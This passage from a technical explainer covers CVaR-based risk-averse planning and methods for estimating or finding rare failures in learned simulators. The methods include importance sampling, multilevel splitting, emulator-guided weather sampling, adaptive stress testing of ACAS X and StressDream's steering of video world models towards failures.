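Trinh and colleagues' two tree search algorithms store a distribution of returns for each action in the tree, either as counts on a fixed grid or as a set of weighted particles, where MuZero would store one average. The search favours actions with a high CVaR and adds a bonus for those it has seldom tried. One of the five test environments resembles the ledge, with a short route where wind can blow the agent off a cliff and a long safe one. Across the benchmarks, the algorithms generally had better worst-case returns and fewer catastrophes than searches that store only averages, though those searches remained competitive on expected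 return. All the searches planned with a given simulator, and Trinh and colleagues leave learned models to future work.

### How many rollouts the tail needs

CVaR at 5 per cent uses only one rollout in 20, and few of those contain the event. For a model with exactly the right $q$ of 0.001:

| Imagined crossings | Number in the worst 5% | Chance of no fall | CVaR without a fall | CVaR with one fall |
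|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 98% | +1 | −9,999 |
| 100 | 5 | 90% | +1 | −1,999 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 37% | +1 | −199 |
| 3,000 | 150 | 5% | +1 | −66 |

The true value is −199. The planner needs to sample only one fall to choose the detour, so about 3,000 rollouts are usually enough. Estimating the CVaR to within about 10 per cent takes about 100 falls, or 100,000 rollouts. Lowering $\alpha$ doesn't reduce the number of rollouts needed for either, because it only gives more weight to falls that the planner has already sampled.

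The convergence result of Trinh and colleagues is consistent with this. They prove that the error in the root's per-step CVaR shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ rollouts, so halving the error takes four times as many rollouts.

1R2R is also limited by drawing only ten candidates. At the ledge, 99 per cent of sets of ten would contain no fall, and always choosing the worst of ten can't raise an outcome's probability more than tenfold, whatever the value of $\alpha$. For a single step, a planner with a mixture or binned model can compute CVaR from the model's probabilities instead of sampling. Over longer rollouts, it can use importance sampling to generate falls more often, then reweight the results to correct for this.

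### Expected value or the tail?

The case for expected value is that it already counts disasters, as long as $q$ is correct and the penalty covers all the harm. Extra caution then only lowers the average reward. Suppose another shortcut gains 100 units with the same risk of a fall. Over 1,000 crossings, a fleet would gain 100,000 units and lose about 10,000, but the CVaR at 5 per cent is −100 for each crossing, so a planner using it would reject the shortcut. Rigter accepts that expected value is sufficient for most applications, and notes that luck averages out when a policy runs many times.

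Designers of safety-critical systems reply that a good average doesn't help the people who suffer the bad outcomes. Rigter gives the example of an aggressive medical treatment that works best for most patients but seriously harms a few. A designer might reasonably prefer a milder treatment, or let each patient choose. Similarly, passengers and regulators may want evidence that a self-driving car acts conservatively in unlikely situations, even if this makes it slower.

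A more practical reason for caution with a learned model is that the correct $q$ is seldom available. On the ledge, CVaR at 5 per cent gives the same scores as expected value with a penalty 20 times as large, as long as $q$ is below 5 per cent. An engineer who can name the hazard may find the larger penalty simpler to set and explain. CVaR extends the same caution to bad outcomes nobody has named, provided the model predicts them and the reward function gives them low reward.

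## Estimating rare-event probabilities and stress testing inside a learned simulator

Sampling 100,000 imagined crossings to estimate a 1-in-1,000 risk is feasible with a small model, but it soon becomes impractical for rarer events or slower models. Engineers then use methods that produce failures more often than ordinary sampling does. Some of these methods estimate how often a failure happens, while others only find an example.

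*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three tasks. Let $x$ stand for everything random in a rollout, such as gusts and loose stones. Falsification looks for any $x$ that leads to a failure. Most-likely failure analysis looks for the failing $x$ with the highest probability density. Failure probability estimation estimates the total probability of all failing $x$. Only this last task gives a $q$ that an engineer can use to calculate the value of the shortcut.

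### The cost of plain sampling

The plain method draws $N$ rollouts and counts the share that fail. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, give the number of rollouts needed for a relative error of $\varepsilon$ as about

$$N \approx \frac{1}{q\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

For $q$ = 1 in 100,000 and a relative error of 10 per cent, this is 10 million rollouts, of which about 100 would fail. Seo, Veer and colleagues (2026) report in *STRESSDREAM* that the driving model Vista takes one to two minutes to generate a 2.5-second clip on one high-end processor. Ten million clips would take that processor at least 19 years.

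### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws rollouts from an altered distribution $g$ in which failures are common, then corrects for the change. If $f$ is the model's own distribution, the estimate is

$$\hat q = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\{x_i \text{ fails}\}\,\frac{f(x_i)}{g(x_i)}.$$

Suppose the model gives a fall a probability of 1 in 100,000, and the engineer raises that probability to one half in sampling. Each sampled fall then has a weight of 1/50,000. If 52 of 100 rollouts end in a fall, the estimate is $0.52/50{,}000$, or 1.04 in 100,000. The relative error is about 10 per cent, the same as for 10 million plain rollouts.

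Over several steps, the weight is the product of the ratios at each step. A mixture or binned model outputs the probabilities needed to compute these ratios. With a diffusion or flow model, the engineer can alter the distribution of the starting noise, which has a known density.

The ideal $g$ is the model's own distribution restricted to failures, but constructing it requires knowing $q$. The cross-entropy method approximates it by repeatedly drawing samples from the current $g$, keeping roughly the most dangerous 1 per cent, and fitting a new $g$ to them with the appropriate weights.

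A badly chosen $g$ can leave a few samples with nearly all the weight. To detect this, Hua, Blanchet and colleagues (2024) calculate the effective sample size, $(\sum_i W_i)^2 / \sum_i W_i^2$, where $W_i$ is the weight of failure $i$, in *Accelerated Sampling of Rare Events using a Neural Network Bias Potential*. They simulated a molecule that could move between two states by two routes, and training sometimes produced a sampler that used only one of them. Similarly, if both loose stones and gusts cause falls, a sampler that generates only the loose-stone falls will underestimate the probability of falling. The effective sample size can still be high, because it is calculated only from the failures the sampler found.

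In 2018, O'Kelly and colleagues applied the cross-entropy method to driving. Their simulated motorway had six cars, five of them controlled by networks trained to imitate recorded human drivers. The sampler could change the cars' starting positions, their starting speeds and part of those networks. It produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as plain sampling.

For an event with a probability of about 12 per million, 100,000 plain simulations gave an estimate of 20 per million with a standard error of 14. The same number of simulations with importance sampling gave the same estimate with a standard error of 9. For an event that happened about twice in 1,000 simulations, importance sampling gave no improvement. Training the sampler took another 500,000 simulations, although a later test with a camera-based driving policy used only 20,000. Importance sampling helped much less here than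 in the ledge calculation, where the engineer knew exactly which event to make more likely.

### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting divides a rare event into stages that are each fairly common. With $k$ stages,

$$q = \prod_{i=1}^{k} P(\text{reach stage } i \mid \text{reached stage } i-1).$$

The program runs a batch of rollouts until some of them reach the first stage. It copies those until it has a full batch again, continues each copy with fresh randomness, and repeats this at every stage. Suppose a fall on the ledge develops in five stages, each with a probability of 1 in 10 once the previous one has happened. A run might give these counts:

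| Stage | Rollouts started | Rollouts that reached it | Estimated probability so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foot lands on the outer stones | 1,000 | 104 | 0.104 |
| Stone tilts | 1,000 | 97 | 0.0101 |
| Foot slips | 1,000 | 110 | 0.00111 |
| Robot loses its balance | 1,000 | 92 | 0.000102 |
| Robot goes over the edge | 1,000 | 101 | 0.0000103 |

The estimate is 1.03 in 100,000. If the counts vary independently, the relative error is

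$$\sqrt{5 \times \frac{0.9}{1{,}000 \times 0.1}} \approx 21\%.$$

Reducing the error to 10 per cent takes 4,500 rollouts per stage, or 22,500 partial rollouts in total, compared with 10 million complete rollouts. In practice the error is somewhat larger, because copies of the same rollout resemble each other.

*Large deviations principle for the Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithm* (2015) states that, for a fixed number of stages, the variance is smallest when the stages have equal probabilities. An adaptive version sets the stages as it runs by repeatedly replacing the rollouts furthest from failure with new ones that get closer. *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case* (Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset, 2014) proves that the adaptive version's estimate is correct on average under ideal resampling. A single run can still give a misleading estimate. With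 fixed stages, for example, the estimate is zero if no rollout reaches the next stage (*Fluctuations of Rare Event Simulation with Monte Carlo Splitting*, 2022).

Splitting also needs a measure of progress towards the failure. If the failure comes without warning, as when a stone suddenly gives way, there are no intermediate stages to copy from, and splitting is no better than plain sampling.

### Sampling error and model error

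Importance sampling and splitting both converge to the model's probability $q$, which may differ from the true probability $p$. If the estimate $\hat q$ is correct on average for the model, its expected squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat q - p)^2\big] = \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}(\hat q)}_{\text{sampling error}} + \underbrace{(q-p)^2}_{\text{model error}}.$$

Suppose the true risk on the ledge is 10 falls in 10,000 crossings and the model's is 5. With plain sampling, the typical errors per 10,000 crossings are:

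| Imagined crossings | Sampling error | Model error | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.2 | 5 | 5.5 |
| 100,000 | 0.7 | 5 | 5.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.2 | 5 | 5.0 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.07 | 5 | 5.0 |

After the first 100,000 crossings, more computation makes the estimate look more precise without making it more accurate. Importance sampling and splitting reach this point with less computation, but they don't remove the model error.

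The engineer can estimate the model error only by comparing the simulator with reality. As calculated earlier, 20 falls in 20,000 real crossings give a plausible range for the fall rate of 6 to 15 per 10,000, which excludes the model's estimate of 5. A useful report therefore gives the sampling error of $\hat q$ and the interval from real data separately.

If the model gives falls zero probability, forcing them into the rollouts does not help. Each forced fall has a weight of zero, because $f(x) = 0$, so the estimate is exactly zero.

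### Weather emulators as guides

A fast learned model can help without adding its own bias to the estimate if a more trusted simulator generates the rollouts. In *AI-boosted rare event sampling to characterize extreme weather*, Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues estimated the frequency of week-long heat waves in PlaSim, a physics-based climate model. They first trained an emulator on 100 years of PlaSim output.

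They then started 400 PlaSim runs on 2 July, with a target week at the beginning of August. At regular intervals, the emulator made 100 forecasts from each run's current state, and the run's score was the average temperature they predicted for the target week. In the later rounds, the program copied runs with high scores and stopped some with low scores.

The program also adjusted the weights to cancel the effect of this selection. If a run becomes four runs, for example, each copy counts a quarter as much. The final probability is a weighted count of heat waves in PlaSim, so the emulator affects only which runs get more computation. With a poor emulator, the estimate is noisier but still correct on average for PlaSim.

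The researchers compared several methods with 50,000 ordinary PlaSim runs:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| 400 PlaSim runs guided by the emulator | accurate up to the 50,000-year limit of the comparison |
| 400 ordinary PlaSim runs | accurate up to about 50 years |
| 400 PlaSim runs guided by the current temperature | stopped finding stronger heat waves beyond about 100 years |
| 50,000 runs of the emulator alone | biased even for events expected once a decade |

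The emulator's own estimate for France was accurate at about 2,000 years only because its curve happened to cross the correct one there. Checking only that point would have missed the model's bias.

Using current temperature as the guide failed because today's temperature is a poor predictor of a heat wave weeks later. The results falsely suggested that heat waves had an upper limit, even though the weights were correct. Someone testing a robot could make the same mistake by measuring progress toward a fall by distance from the edge if loose stones caused the falls.

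For events expected once in 10,000 years, the emulator-guided method was generally over 100 times as efficient as ordinary runs. The exception was the precision of the probability estimate for France, where the gain fell to about tenfold for the rarest events. Lancelin and colleagues do not establish how well PlaSim's extremes match those of the real climate. Running the physics model removes the emulator's error, but any error in the physics model remains.

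### Adaptive stress testing

An engineer who wants to fix a policy may need an example of a failure more than an exact rate. Adaptive stress testing, which Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, describe in detail, trains a second agent to cause failures. This agent controls the random disturbances in the simulator, such as wind or the behaviour of other vehicles. It looks for the sequence with the highest density that ends in a failure:

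$$\max_{x_0,\dots,x_{H-1}} \prod_{t=0}^{H-1} f(x_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{subject to } s_H \text{ being a failure}.$$

At each step, the agent receives $\log f(x_t \mid s_t)$ as its reward, so the rewards add up to the logarithm of the product. At the end, it receives a bonus for a failure, or a penalty equal to the distance by which it missed one. The penalty guides the search before the agent has found any failure. If the bonus is large enough, the agent first finds a failure and then searches for more probable ones.

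One version of adaptive stress testing controls only the seeds of the simulator's random number generator, so it works with software whose internal state is inaccessible. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports that deep reinforcement learning found failures more efficiently than tree search, and that the failures it found were more likely to occur.

Lee and colleagues tested a prototype of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots how to avoid other aircraft. Their search found near-collisions in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters and 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters. In one three-aircraft case, the system told all the pilots to climb at the same rate, so the aircraft drew closer horizontally without separating vertically. The developers already knew of this rare fault and were working on it, which suggests the search can find real problems.

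The 18 per cent is not an accident rate, because the researchers chose starting positions likely to lead to near-collisions and the search ran 2,000 simulations from each one.

### Steering a video model towards failure

Seo and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the UNISafe filter, search for failures in video world models. In the diffusion models they use, the recent images, the planned actions and the starting noise together determine the generated video. Their method, StressDream, keeps the images and actions fixed and changes the noise:

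1. Generate a video from random noise.
2. Ask a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, whether the unwanted event happens. The score is $\log P(\text{yes}) - \log P(\text{no})$.
3. Calculate how the video would have to change to raise the score, and use that direction to adjust the noise.
4. Keep the noise similar to the random noise used in training, then generate a new video and repeat.

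Step 3 uses an approximation because calculating the exact effect of the noise through about 50 denoising steps takes a lot of computation. Step 4 prevents the search from reaching noise the model was never trained on. Vista's noise has 921,600 entries, and a random vector of that size almost always has a length within a few units of 960. An all-zero vector has the highest density, but the model would almost never have received anything like it. The plausibility constraint therefore penalises unusual lengths, correlations between entries and uneven frequency patterns.

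The researchers first tested StressDream on a simulated car whose steering reversed with probability 0.2 at each time step. For each of 5,000 combinations of a starting position and a series of actions, they ran the true simulator 10,000 times and counted a failure as possible if any run entered a forbidden circle. With 10 optimisation steps, StressDream detected more of the possible failures than taking the worst of 10 random rollouts did, and it rarely flagged safe cases. Without the plausibility constraint, it generated many failures that could not happen.

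The next test used Ctrl-World, a video model of a robot arm, on six tasks such as pouring coffee beans and stacking blocks. The researchers had fine-tuned the model on both successes and failures. On 100 recorded failures, the model predicted failure in 54 per cent of cases with random generation and 94 per cent with StressDream.

StressDream also predicted failures for some attempts that had succeeded. Seo and colleagues argue that many of these attempts were risky and succeeded by luck. That is plausible, since a careless movement may spill an open bag only some of the time. Repeating the same actions many times on the real robot would show how many of the warnings were false.

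They then used the warnings to improve a robot policy. They fine-tuned it on 40 successful demonstrations per task, giving a tenth of the usual weight to those that StressDream could turn into failures. In 20 trials per task, the policy's success rate rose from 39 to 71 per cent, and it did better on every task than a version trained with equal weights. Failures were common in these tasks to begin with, so the result does not show how well the method would reduce a 1-in-1,000 risk.

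### Collisions that the model had never learned

The most informative control compared two versions of Vista, one with extra training on data that included collisions and one without it. Seo and colleagues tried to steer the version without collision training into crashes, but its videos matched the description of a collision less well than random, unsteered videos from the other version. In one example, the other car vanished instead of being hit.

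StressDream failed to produce a crash in Vista, which Seo and colleagues interpret as evidence that it does not invent events outside the model's distribution. It also made coffee beans spill from an open bag but not from a closed one. However, an unsuccessful search is weak evidence of safety. Vista produced no crash because it had not learned about crashes, while the closed bag produced no spill because spilling was physically unlikely. An engineer who knew only that both searches had failed could not tell these cases apart.

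### Why a failure found by search has no probability

A search for the most likely failure returns a single sequence of events, while the failure rate is the total probability of all sequences that end in failure. Suppose one sequence of gusts that makes the robot fall has a probability of 1 in a million. Loose stones can cause a fall in 1,000 different ways, each with a probability of 1 in 10 million. The search returns the gusts, although falls from loose stones are 100 times as likely in total.

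Adaptive stress testing reports a density for each failure, not a probability. For one near-collision, Lee and colleagues give a density of $5.3 \times 10^{-18}$, which they describe as an unnormalised measure of likelihood. This number would change if they measured climb rates in metres instead of feet.

StressDream's plausibility constraint doesn't provide a probability either. Suppose the robot falls whenever one particular entry of the noise is below −6, which happens about once in a billion samples. Setting that entry just below −6 changes the length of Vista's noise vector from about 960 to 960.02. This is well within its normal variation, so the constraint would accept this fall as readily as one with a probability of 1 in 1,000.

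The engineer can centre a new sampling distribution on a failure found by search and estimate the failure's probability with importance weights. This is difficult if the search moved the noise a long way. For a standard Gaussian shifted by a distance of 30, the logarithms of the weights have a standard deviation of 30, so one sample would usually dominate the estimate. It is safer, as with BASIN-LENS, to draw a large ordinary sample from the conditions that led to the failure, but the engineer still needs to know how often those conditions occur.

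### Failures that exist only in the simulator

Like a planner, a search for failures can exploit a model's errors, but it tends to find disasters that could not really happen. If the model sometimes lets the robot's foot sink through solid stone, the search may return that as the easiest way to make the robot fall.

Some near-collisions in the ACAS X study depended on a pilot suddenly steering towards another aircraft. Lee and colleagues consider these cases even rarer than their model predicts, because the simulator left out the early alerts that warn real pilots about nearby traffic. O'Kelly and colleagues found many sideswipes partly because they measured the time to a collision from the centre of the car, which gives a sideswipe a lower value than a front or rear impact. StressDream sometimes raises the vision-language model's score without meaningfully changing the video.

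Rerunning a failed rollout with new random seeds checks whether the failure occurred by chance, but the new rollouts still contain the model's errors. The engineer therefore needs to reproduce the failure in a trusted physics simulator or in a safe real test, as the Gemini Robotics team did with props. If the failure occurs only in the learned model, training the policy to avoid it could make the robot stop using a safe action.
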